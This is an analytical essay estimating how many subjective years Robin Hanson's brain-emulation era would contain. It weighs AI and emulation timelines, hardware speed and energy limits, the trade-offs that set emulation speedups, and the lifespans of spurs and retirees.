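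They also disagreed about who would benefit. Shulman thought the leading project would keep its emulations to itself and use them for research, or that a government would seize it. Hanson thought this ignored opportunity cost, because a company that uses an emulation in-house gives up the rent a customer would have paid, so owning the cheapest emulations gives it no special advantage in research. Shulman answered that research was worth more to the only group that knew how to make cheap emulations, since selling them would soon give the secret away. Hanson also doubted that copies would cooperate for long, because twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

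The delay before sales begin matters most for the length of the era. By Hanson's account, it could last months or years, which is as long as the whole era he later calculated. If a project spent that time running millions of emulated researchers in private, the world might get de novo AI without ever having had an emulation economy.

### Is de novo AI still centuries away?

The count depends on de novo AI being far off when emulations arrive. In 2016, Alexander argued that Hanson had weighed the evidence for this unevenly. Hanson set aside surveys of AI researchers, which mostly put human-level AI less than 50 years away, and relied on his own informal conversations instead. For emulations, he accepted a few enthusiasts' estimate of a century and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. Alexander also pointed out that engineers don't usually develop a technology by copying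 biology. They built cars without artificial muscles and aeroplanes without flapping wings.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* complains more generally that Hanson never explains when a past trend is a good guide to an unprecedented event. A commenter replied that the critic offered no other basis for estimating rates. AI progress can now be measured more directly than it was in the informal estimates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Many of the tasks come from software engineering and machine-learning research. The estimate is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is at least eight doublings in three years, during which the world economy grew by roughly a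 tenth.

This is hard to reconcile with AI research advancing a fixed distance per doubling of the economy, but it doesn't show how much distance is left. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, success half the time is a low standard for most jobs, and benchmark tasks are tidier than research projects. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have called it misguided to predict future AI abilities from METR's graph. Even so, a steady pace of 5 to 10% every 20 years no longer looks like a reasonable default.

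Forecasters disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, though few expect AI to progress as slowly as Hanson's count requires. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050, and a group of forecasters with strong track records said 2047. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On LessWrong, a discussion site where many people expect AI much sooner, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) puts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Its author wrote the memo with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote most of the appendices.

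Hanson's forecasts are slightly earlier than his count would suggest. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were the latest impressive demonstrations, gives a median of about 2150 for human-level AI of any kind, with wide uncertainty. Hanson is fairly sure it won't come within thirty years. He says such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. In 1983, when he was a physics student, AI demonstrations impressed him so much that he left for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed full human-level AI arriving in 60 to 90 years.

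Hanson proposes judging AI's progress by how much it earns rather than by demonstrations. If AI were close to replacing people, it would earn a large and growing share of what the economy pays for work, and he says that share has long been tiny and has risen very slowly. The share is still tiny. Reuters, citing a source, put the annualised revenue of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, at more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, about 0.06% of world output. But that figure was up from $100 million in 2023. By Hanson's test, AI's small share still supports his view, but its growth is now too fast to do so, although revenue can stop growing long before AI takes over most work.

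Hanson also thinks emulations are only "a bit more likely" than language models to be the first human-level machine intelligence, a much weaker claim than the book's premise. His estimate implies a large chance that the era never happens, though it could still be long if emulations arrive decades before language models reach human level.

### How far off is brain emulation?

AI has attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, while emulation remains a small field. In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. They identify experimental data as the bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of any organism's whole brain at the level of single neurons. For animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, faithful emulation might be possible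 within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping the wiring of even a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and having people check the automated tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. The LessWrong memo estimates that scanning one human brain with current electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost something like $100 billion. An optimised version of a newer method, which swells the tissue so that ordinary optical microscopes can resolve the connections, might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost $4 billion. If people then spent three and a half hours correcting the tracing of each neuron,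 as they did for one sample of human cortex, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

AI can probably take over most of that checking, so emulation depends partly on progress in AI. But an emulation needs more than a map of the wiring. Researchers have had the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, and the best simulation of the worm moves plausibly but cannot learn, because its connection strengths are fixed. In a living brain, connections change over minutes, hours and days, and nobody knows the rules for those changes well enough to simulate them. The microscopes that can show individual connections destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to follow one connection as it changes over a week.

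This is the most important gap for Hanson's scenario. An emulation with fixed connections might behave normally for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn a job, let alone have a career lasting a subjective century. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human brain emulation "likely a few decades away", which sounds close to the experts' 2050 estimate for AI. The LessWrong memo broadly accepts Schons's timeline but suggests that it is for a generic human brain with fixed connections. Hanson's scenario requires something more demanding, a copy of a particular person who can go on learning.

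### A shorter era, or none

The objections lead to two outcomes. If emulations come first and then quickly produce de novo AI, there is an era, and its length depends on the disputed returns to research. If de novo AI comes first, those returns don't matter, because emulations would enter an economy that AI already runs.

Under the first outcome, the era can be very short even if Hanson is right about research. Suppose de novo AI would have arrived in 2050 at the economy's present pace, and emulations arrive in 2045. At the present rate of one doubling every 15 years, those five years are a third of a doubling, which takes about ten days in an economy that doubles monthly. For the era to last ten doublings, emulations would have had to arrive in 1900.

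On current evidence, de novo AI looks more likely to come first. The memo estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, human emulations would still take at least about a year, or six months if nearly everything worked the first time. Researchers would have to grow neurons to study how they change, test the whole process on mice, and only then scan a person. Faster thinking doesn't make neurons mature faster, and each batch needs at least one to three months.

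The early emulations would also be expensive. The memo's central estimate is that each one would need 20,000 high-end AI chips, mostly to hold the state of the connections in memory, at a cost of about $40,000 an hour. That is 40 to 200 times the cost of hiring a skilled person for the same work, depending on how much faster than a person the emulation can run, and AI would presumably be cheaper than the person. Later emulations might need far less computing. One estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is hundreds of times lower than the memo's figure for simulating its biology. But the same advances in hardware would also help an AI designed for the work, which doesn't have to reproduce a brain's inefficiencies. Emulations might then exist, perhaps in large numbers, without earning the wages on which Hanson's economy depends.

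Emulations would have an era of their own only if de novo AI failed to replace skilled workers for long enough that emulation could catch up. This could happen if Hanson is right that today's systems are another round of impressive demonstrations and the hard part is still ahead. Emulation researchers would then need decades of progress on how brains change, much more money, and computers cheap enough to run a mind for less than a human wage. Funding close to the scale of AI funding would help, but nobody is offering it.

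The other way is for governments to stop AI development after it has become useful for science but before it makes emulated workers uncompetitive. The memo treats this as the best case for emulation, and gives about a 1% chance that emulations would help with safety and countries would also agree on a moratorium. If the agreement has a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, as in one of the memo's examples, it has about a 35% chance of surviving the year needed to build emulations, and about a 15% chance of surviving both that year and the following ten months of an emulation economy. By then, the people tempted to break it would include emulations, who would have decades of subjective time in every calendar month to work on AI.

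## How fast would emulated minds run?

Hanson thinks hardware could, at reasonable cost, run emulations at least a million times faster than people. But he estimates that employers and emulations would choose to run most emulations only about a thousand times faster, because faster minds have to live closer together and slower ones find their skills out of date.

### What the hardware allows

In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares brains with electronics. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. Hanson supposes that a parallel program could simulate the neuron's reaction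 in 10,000 of these switching cycles, which would take 15 nanoseconds, or about a millionth of the time the neuron needs.

The figure of 10,000 cycles is a guess about software that nobody has written, and the record-holding circuit is not a working computer. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI and many brain simulations, tick about once a nanosecond. At that rate, 10,000 cycles take 10 microseconds, and the speedup is 2,000. Even the clock rate overstates how fast the chip works. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Nvidia's A100 GPU takes about 30 cycles to reach its nearest store of data and 200 to 350 cycles to reach the next one.

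Adding more chips doesn't remove these delays. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the limits and effects of faster computing, distinguishes the total amount of computation in a task from its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors cannot finish a task sooner than its critical path allows. Amdahl's law expresses the same limit as a formula. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by

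1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

which never exceeds 1 / (1 − p), however large n gets.

A brain suits parallel computing well, because billions of neurons work side by side. But the state of a brain at one moment depends on its state just before, so a simulation has to go through the moments in order. The finer the time steps it uses, the less time it has for each:

| Time step in the model | Steps per subjective second | Time available per step at 1,000 times human speed | Clock cycles per step at 1 GHz |
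| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,000 |
| 0.1 millisecond | 10,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 100 |
| 1 microsecond | 1 million | 1 nanosecond | 1 |

Some large simulations have used steps of a millisecond, which would give a kilo-em enough time to compute each step on ordinary chips. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* ranks models from pure simulation to full emulation, and those at the emulation end use steps of microseconds or less to capture fast processes inside cells. If a faithful emulation needs steps that small, a kilo-em could not run on anything like a present GPU, because each step would have to finish within one clock cycle. A special-purpose circuit made from the fastest known switches would have time for about 670 successive switches per step, which might be enough.

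Light speed limits how large a fast computer can be. Sandberg explains that parts of a computer can interact within one cycle only if light can cross the gap between them in that time, which is about 30 centimetres for a one-nanosecond cycle. Emulations can tolerate longer delays because nerve signals are slow. The fastest fibres take about 1.25 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain, while electronic signals cross a 100-metre hall in two thirds of a microsecond, about 1/1,900 of that time. So the hardware for an emulation running a thousand times faster than people could fill a data centre, but one running a million times faster would need hardware about the size of a brain.

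Heat makes a million-fold speedup difficult. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Equally efficient hardware would use 20 kilowatts at 1,000 times human speed and 20 megawatts at a million times. Removing 20 kilowatts of heat from a building is easy, but 20 megawatts in the volume of a brain would destroy the machine. Hanson acknowledges in *Scales* that the million-fold speedup depends on energy and cooling being cheap enough. He hopes for reversible hardware, which saves energy by undoing its computations instead of erasing their results. Cooling pipes also fill roughly half the volume of his emulation cities, and might bring in ice slurry and carry out nearly boiling water.

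The physical limits on speed are much higher. Sandberg estimates that ordinary matter can make at most around 10^15 transitions a second, because the energy needed to go faster would break chemical bonds. Present computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly. Physics therefore doesn't rule out a kilo-em, although one might not be possible on current chips.

Dealing with the physical world is harder to speed up. A camera that takes pictures a thousand times as often collects a thousandth of the light in each one. A robot arm that takes half a second to move would keep a kilo-em waiting more than eight subjective minutes. Hanson therefore expects fast emulations with physical jobs to have very small bodies, about a millimetre tall for a kilo-em, and most of the others to work in virtual reality.

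### How fast present simulations run

Brain simulations don't yet come close to a thousand times human speed, except on very small networks. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reviews earlier attempts to simulate large pieces of cortex on supercomputers, all of which ran much slower than real time. Other groups have used a smaller network as a common test, the cortical microcircuit, which models the tissue beneath about a square millimetre of the cortex's surface and has some 80,000 neurons and 300 million connections. In *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020), a gaming graphics card ran it at almost real time. Kurth, Senk and colleagues ran it faster than real time on a single conventional compute node in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021).

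BrainScaleS, a family of chips that imitate neurons with analogue circuits, is at the other extreme. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) reports that the first generation runs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than biological neurons.

| Network | Hardware | Computing time per second of biological time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 billion neurons, modelled on cat visual cortex | Supercomputer with 147,456 processors | 643 seconds for each hertz of average firing rate |
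| 64 million neurons | K computer | just under 600 seconds |
| 20 million neurons | JUGENE supercomputer | under 240 seconds |
| Cortical microcircuit | Desktop processor | 62.7 seconds |
| Cortical microcircuit | Data-centre GPU (Nvidia V100) | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
| Cortical microcircuit | Gaming GPU (Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti) | 1.1 to 1.4 seconds |
| Cortical microcircuit | One conventional compute node, 2021 | under 1 second |
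| Up to 512 neurons per chip | BrainScaleS | 0.0001 to 0.001 seconds |

A kilo-em would need the speed in the last row for a network about 50 times larger than the one in the first.

BrainScaleS is fast because its circuits physically behave like neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do. Each circuit has a voltage that rises and falls as a neuron's does, at a speed set by its components. A current I charges a capacitance C to a voltage V in time CV/I, so small capacitors and large currents make a fast neuron. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that the engineers chose large currents to make the circuits more precise. As a result, the chips cannot run slowly enough to interact with the world in real time. The large system described in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) ran 10,000 times faster than biology. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2,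 runs 1,000 times faster than biology, so an hour of biological time takes 3.6 seconds. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) presents this speed as a way to run long experiments quickly.

These chips show that electronic neurons can work at Hanson's typical speed, but not that a whole brain could, most obviously because a brain is so much larger. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which at 512 neurons per chip would take 168 million chips. The chips would also have to pass signals among themselves a thousand times as often as brain regions do. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies memory and the connections between processors, rather than raw computing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, and a small network on one chip largely avoids both.

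Energy use also grows with size and speed. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports that the most energy-efficient GPU in its comparison used 0.3 microjoules each time a signal crossed a connection, while running 25 times slower than real time. If a human brain has 100 trillion connections and a signal crosses each one once a second, an emulation with that efficiency would need 30 megawatts at human speed and 30 gigawatts at a thousand times that speed, roughly the United Kingdom's average electricity use. Newer hardware is more efficient, but matching the brain would require over a million times the efficiency of that GPU.

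The neurons in these networks are also much simpler than real ones. The usual models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. The emulation report's most detailed models divide each neuron into compartments, let connections grow and disappear, and include the chemical systems that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Each addition requires more computation per step. Researchers using a digital computer can add this detail and accept a slower simulation, but in BrainScaleS much of the neuron model is built into the circuit, so adding a missing process might mean designing a new chip.

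Analogue hardware is also poorly suited to an economy based on copying minds. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) notes that manufacturing flaws make each circuit behave slightly differently, and users have to adjust the settings to compensate. An employer who copied a trained worker onto a million such machines would have to make sure that every copy still behaved like her. Hanson expects emulation hardware to be digital, which would avoid this problem but give up the speed of analogue circuits.

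A fast brain needs surroundings that run equally fast. In *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020) gave small networks simple bodies and surroundings, and had to speed up the surroundings by several orders of magnitude to match the networks. Virtual offices would provide fast enough surroundings for emulations.

### What a faster mind would cost

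Suppose a chip can simulate a thousand neurons at human speed by updating them in turn. If it simulates only one neuron, it can run that neuron a thousand times faster. A kilo-em, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, therefore needs about a thousand times as many chips as one running at human speed, so Hanson treats cost as nearly proportional to speed.

Adding processors speeds up an emulation until every part of the brain that can run separately has its own. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed. Going faster than that requires faster circuits, and each further 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost.

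At the slow end, the limit is memory. Katja Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains the reasoning, which Hanson had asked her to help put numbers on. An emulation needs roughly the same memory at any speed, because its brain contains the same information. If memory costs m per hour, and computing costs c per hour at human speed, an emulation running at speedup s costs

m + c × s per calendar hour, or c + m/s per subjective hour.

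Halving an emulation's speed nearly halves its hourly cost when computing is most of that cost, but saves almost nothing when memory is. The slowest emulations should therefore run at around s = m/c, where the two costs are equal. Hanson used Grace's figures for the brain to estimate that this speed is between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, a two-year era would last about six milliseconds for these emulations.

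Simulating a mouse brain would take more of today's chips for their memory than for their computing speed. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that the simulation needs 0.1 petaflops of computing (10^14 operations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU can compute that fast but has only 0.288 terabytes of memory, so the simulation needs four to seven of them. Together they have enough computing power to run it at four to seven times the mouse's natural speed, if the connections between them can keep up. Running it more slowly would save no hardware, because it would still need the same amount of memory.

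A retired emulation could avoid this by keeping its mind on cheap disks and loading a little at a time, so such extremely low speeds could make sense for it, but not for a worker. If fast memory stays expensive, an employer would rather have one emulation do seven jobs in turn than pay for the memory of seven slow copies. This favors running emulations faster than people, but it matters little once computing is most of the cost, and it doesn't explain why anyone would stop at a thousand times human speed.

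### Why about a thousand times

Keith Henson, who also wrote about a future of uploaded minds, expected them to keep speeding up until they reached the limit of the hardware. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Henson On Ems*, Henson predicted a "Red Queen" race, in which everyone speeds up to keep pace with everyone else. He imagined minds running a million times faster than people, in settlements a few hundred metres across, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling.

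The settlements have to be small because of signal delay. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson calculates that at a million times human speed, a message to the other side of the Earth and back would take three subjective days. At light speed along the surface, the round trip would take closer to a day and a half, which is still too long for a conversation. Hanson agrees that delay matters, but concludes that it would stop most emulations from running anywhere near that fast.

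People don't notice a delay in conversation if it is shorter than their reaction time, which is about 0.1 seconds. For an emulation with speedup s, that becomes 0.1/s seconds of calendar time. Light has to make the trip in both directions, so the greatest distance at which two emulations can talk without noticing a delay is

d = (300,000 km per second × 0.1 seconds) / (2 × s) = 15,000 km / s

A kilo-em has a reaction time of 100 microseconds, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back. Two kilo-ems on opposite sides of a large city could therefore just about talk normally. Better technology won't help much, because communication is already close to the speed of light, as Sandberg points out. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of light speed, which would reduce the distance to 10.5 kilometres.

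Financial markets already have a version of this problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* points out that trading machines can't usefully exchange information with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away, because prices change before the message arrives.

The pressure in the other direction comes from careers. For a worker's skills to last until retirement, a career of about a subjective century has to fit into one doubling, which takes a speedup of about 1,200 if the economy doubles every month. The two arguments work against each other as speed increases:

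| Speedup | Greatest distance for talking without delay | Subjective time in one month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15,000 km | 1 month |
| 100 | 150 km | 8 years |
| 250 | 60 km | 21 years |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 83 years |
| 4,000 | 3.75 km | 333 years |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 83,000 years |

At around 1,000 times human speed, an emulation can talk to a whole city and also have nearly a full career before the economy doubles. In *Variations*, Hanson estimates that most emulations would run within a factor of four of this speed, so between 250 and 4,000 times human speed. The low end fits the career argument badly. At 250 times human speed, the month the economy takes to double lasts only 21 subjective years, so a century-long career would span nearly five doublings.

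Both arguments give a speedup of about 1,000 partly by coincidence. The distance limit depends on the size of cities, not on economic growth, while the career limit depends entirely on the economy's doubling time. If the economy doubles every six to twelve months, as in the estimates for automated industry, a century-long career requires a speedup of only 100 to 200. Emulations could then run at about 100 to 1,000 times human speed without either problem, and Hanson's estimate would be near the top of that range. If the economy doubled every week, they would have to choose between keeping up with their jobs and talking across the city.

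Hanson's account of training also weakens the career argument. Employers can spread the cost of training one emulation over all its copies, so they lose little per copy if the skills go out of date. Most copies are spurs, which have no career to protect. But employers can't avoid the time it takes to gain experience. Hanson expects most emulations to be near a peak productive age of 50 subjective years or more, and someone has to live through those years while the job stays roughly the same. That is a good reason to run trainees fast, but it applies to their copies only if they work closely with the trainees or with others who run at that speed.

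The distance argument is weaker than a table of kilometres suggests. Hanson cites a finding that cities with twice the population are about 10% more productive per person today. Suppose an emulation's productivity depended in the same way on how many others it could talk to without delay. Doubling its speed would halve the distance over which it could do so, cutting the area within reach to a quarter and its productivity by about 17%. Quadrupling its speed would cut its productivity by about a third. These losses would matter in a competitive economy, but an emulation might accept them if it had something important to gain from speed. It might also lose less, since it would mainly need to talk to its own team, whose members could live close together.

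Hanson answers that most tasks need to be done by a certain time, and finishing much sooner brings little extra reward. An emulation would also need to talk to particular people, who might not be nearby. So most emulations would have no reason to give up contact with the rest of the city. But if finishing sooner is worth little, running slower than 1,000 times human speed would often be fine too, as long as the worker didn't need a long career.

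Many emulations besides the fast managers and programmers would also run at speeds other than the typical one. An emulation that controls a machine would match the machine's speed, and one that deals with biological humans would slow down to nearly theirs. Emulations would usually run faster during leisure than at work, so that they spend less calendar time away from the job. Because emulations that talk to each other a lot need similar speeds, Hanson expects them to gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below it. If one standard were 1,000 times human speed, the next ones down and up would be about 125 and 8,000 times.

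### Minds that run too fast

Competition could make emulations faster than is good for the economy. Sandberg says an ordinary market settles at the speed beyond which going faster costs more than it gains. But if most of the gains go to whoever is fastest, it can be profitable to exceed the efficient speed for a while to drive out slower rivals. He warns that this could lead to overinvestment in overly fast systems. He cites claims that being one millisecond faster in high-frequency trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Much of that money comes from getting ahead of another trader in the queue, which doesn't benefit anyone else.

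Emulations would have similar contests over speed. Hanson thinks a faster mind could often win an argument or a negotiation, and that emulations would see speed as a sign of status. If both sides in a negotiation double their speed, neither gains an advantage, but both pay more per hour and can talk normally with fewer people. They could avoid this by agreeing on a speed for the meeting, but each would be tempted to think faster between sentences.

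The cost of hardware would discourage some competition over speed. An emulation that doubles its speed also doubles its hardware bill, and it cannot keep that up for long unless it earns more. Temporary speedups would cost less, so competition might affect a few important hours much more than the typical working life.

### How speeds would change over the era

The first emulations would run at roughly human speed, according to *Variations*. Hanson then expects an early transition of most of them to a much faster common speed. The chapter summary doesn't give a duration for this transition, but each of his two pressures suggests why it would eventually happen. Early emulations would work among biological humans in an economy that still doubles slowly, so they would have little to gain from running a thousand times faster than their colleagues. Once most of their colleagues are emulations and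 the economy doubles every month, a worker at human speed would be too slow to keep up with either.

After that, typical speeds may slowly decline. As the economy grows, cities spread out and signals take longer to cross them. An emulation that wants to keep talking to the whole city has to slow down in proportion to the distance.

How much emulations would slow down depends on how tightly cities can pack their hardware. Ten doublings make the economy about a thousand times larger. If the main city's area grew by the same factor, the city would become 32 times wider, and emulations would have to slow from 1,000 to about 30 times human speed to keep talking across it. If its volume grew by that factor instead, equally in all three dimensions, the city would become ten times wider and emulations would slow to 100 times human speed. Hanson expects a much gentler decline than either. He also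 expects computing hardware to get steadily cheaper and use less energy per operation, which would let cities fit more of it into the same space.

Long careers would also keep emulations from slowing down much. When the economy doubles every month, an emulation running at 30 times human speed has only two and a half subjective years between doublings. Workers with long careers would probably give up real-time conversation with the far side of the city before they accepted so little time between doublings. The city would then divide into districts small enough for residents to talk to each other at full speed, and messages between districts would arrive with a noticeable delay.

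## How many subjective years would the era contain, and who would live them?

An era's serial length is the number of doublings times the doubling time times the speedup. Each input comes from its own argument (about AI research, factories and the size of cities), and each is uncertain. The serial lengths below are plain arithmetic on those inputs, not forecasts that Hanson has published:

| Case | Doublings | Doubling time | Speedup | Calendar length | Serial length |
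| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's round numbers | 10 | 1 month | 1,000 | 10 months | 833 years |
| A century-long career fits in a month | 10 | 1 month | 1,200 | 10 months | 1,000 years |
| Few doublings, slow minds | 5 | 1 month | 250 | 5 months | 104 years |
| Many doublings, fast minds | 20 | 1 month | 4,000 | 20 months | 6,667 years |
| Very fast growth | 10 | 1 week | 1,000 | 10 weeks | about 190 years |
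| Growth limited by factories | 10 | 1 year | 1,000 | 10 years | 10,000 years |
| De novo AI nearly ready when emulations arrive | 1/3 | 1 month | 1,000 | 10 days | 28 years |
| The critics' "few hours" | almost none | 1 month | 1,000 | 5 hours | about 7 months |

Hanson gives a longer figure than his ten centuries in *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, a post on what might follow the emulations, where he writes that typical ems "may experience millennia". At 1,000 times human speed, even two millennia would take the full two calendar years.

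### How much the answer could move

An error in any input changes the serial length in the same proportion. Hanson estimates ten doublings and a typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, but allows the first to be off by a factor of two and the second by a factor of four. With monthly doubling, his lowest values give 104 years and his highest give 6,667, which is 64 times as long. But each extreme requires both estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If the two errors are independent and the ranges express similar confidence, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 4.7 either way, or roughly 180 to 3,900 years.

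That range assumes a month-long doubling time. Oddly, if the number of doublings and the speedup stay the same, slower growth makes the era longer, so Bryan Caplan's bottlenecks would help Hanson's case. At today's rate of one doubling every 15 years, ten doublings would take 150 calendar years, and a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 150,000 subjective years.

This argument only works if AI research slows down along with the economy. Suppose emulated researchers need ten calendar months to build de novo AI, whether the economy doubles ten times in that period or less than once. The serial length is 833 years in both cases. A critic who claims the era would be short therefore has to argue that the research would go quickly, because slow factories alone wouldn't shorten the era.

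As in Hanson's own argument, the serial length also doesn't depend on the doubling time if emulations choose their speed so that a career just fits into one doubling. With N doublings and careers of C subjective years, the serial length is then N × C. Hanson's ten centuries are ten consecutive careers, so the length of a career matters as much as the number of doublings. Hanson usually puts a career at about a century, but the summary of his book says that emulations become uncompetitive with younger ones "within a subjective few centuries". Ten three-century careers would give an era of 3,000 years. With monthly doubling, they would also require a speedup of 3,600, and two emulations running that fast could talk without noticeable delay only if they were within about four kilometres of each other.

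That distance limit is what stops the doubling time from cancelling at every rate of growth. Let T be the doubling time in calendar years. If emulations refuse to go above some top speed S, because they want to keep talking to the rest of the city, then the era lasts

N × C, if T is at least C / S

N × S × T, if T is shorter than that

At a top speed of 1,000 times human speed, a 100-year career takes 36.5 days. If the economy doubles in that time, the era lasts 1,000 subjective years. Hanson's doubling time of a month is slightly shorter, so his round numbers give 833 years. Shorter doubling times shorten the era in proportion. With slower growth, the era still lasts 1,000 years if emulations slow down until a career just fits within one doubling time, but it lasts longer if they keep running at top speed. With yearly doubling, the era could therefore last anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000 subjective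 years.

The typical speedup may change during the era, in which case the serial length is the average speedup times the calendar length. Hanson expects speeds to decline slowly as cities spread out. If the speedup fell smoothly from 1,000 to 500 over ten months, the era would hold about 600 subjective years. If the main city grew ten times wider and everyone slowed down enough to keep talking across it, the speedup would fall from 1,000 to 100 and the era would hold about 330 subjective years. Most of those years would come early, with about 75 in the first calendar month and only about nine in the last.

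### The minds that live through it

Almost nobody would experience the whole serial length. In an era lasting two calendar years, different minds would live for very different amounts of subjective time:

| Mind | Speed relative to a human | Subjective time lived during the era |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spur | 1,000 | an hour to a working day |
| Worker with a one-century career | 1,000 | 100 years, in 37 calendar days |
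| Worker with a three-century career | 1,000 | 300 years, in 110 calendar days |
| Mind that runs at the typical speed throughout | 1,000 | 2,000 years |
| Biological human | 1 | 2 years |
| Retiree at a millionth of human speed | 0.000001 | about 1 minute |

The fastest affordable minds would be as many times faster than the typical worker as the typical worker is than a biological human. A mind running a million times faster than people, if anyone could cool its hardware, would finish a century-long career in 53 calendar minutes and could live 570 years in the critics' five hours. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson estimates that cost is roughly proportional to speed over a range of at least a factor of a trillion. He calls the inequality in speeds "immense", because an emulation whose career and investments go badly can keep slowing down for a very long time before it reaches the cheapest speed.

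Most of the minds in the table's first row would live through very little of the era. Spurs do most of the work in Hanson's scenario, and many of their tasks take a subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds of calendar time at 1,000 times human speed. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, puts a spur's lifespan at a couple of subjective hours. If each spur lasted two hours, hardware that runs one mind at a time could host nearly nine million of them in succession over two years.

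Counting minds gives a different picture of the era than counting hours does. Suppose a worker lives 24-hour subjective days, works for 12 hours of each, and every morning makes ten spurs that each work for two hours and then end. Over a century-long career, she makes about 365,000 spurs. All but one of the minds in this example are spurs, and the average mind lives for 4.4 hours. But the spurs account for only 20 of the 44 hours of experience each day. They do 20 of the 32 hours of work, because they exist only to work, while she also rests and sleeps. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts employers' costs by a factor of two or three.

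The average of 4.4 hours depends on counting each spur as a separate mind. A spur remembers its original's whole life up to the moment of copying, so a spur one hour old may remember sixty years. In the draft paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe such copies as psychologically mature but chronologically young. They expect ordinary software practice to produce extremely large numbers of short lives, because an owner can delete an outdated mind and immediately run a newer one on the same machine.

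Hanson thinks emulations would instead regard the end of a spur as choosing to forget part of their own lives. On that view, the worker in the example has one life with 44-hour days and forgets 20 hours of each. The Reason reviewer finds this hard to believe and expects copies to resist being ended. The total hours of experience are the same on either view, but the number of lives and their average length differ.

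### What it would take to see the whole era

A worker who retires doesn't have to stop running, and how fast she can go on living depends on her savings. Suppose her career lasts exactly one doubling of the economy, her investments grow as fast as the economy does, and the cost of living is proportional to speed. Let x be the amount she saves for each unit she spends on running herself. With a rate of return r = ln 2 / T, her savings at the end of the career come to

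x × (e^(rT) − 1) / r = x / r

in units of her running cost per unit of calendar time. The income from those savings is r × (x / r) = x. If she has saved a tenth of what she spent, she can retire at a tenth of her working speed without touching her capital. Someone who retires this way after the first month of a ten-month era runs at 100 times human speed for the remaining nine months and lives another 75 subjective years.

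To keep running at full speed until the end, she would have to earn twice her living costs throughout her career and save half. Hanson expects competition to hold wages within about a factor of four of hardware costs, so this is possible for some workers but not for the many who earn little more than they need. Falling hardware prices would help savers.

Besides the obstacle of money, Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, much as large software becomes hard to change. The oldest person on record lived to 122, so nobody knows what a human mind would be like after 800 years of experience, even on hardware that never aged.

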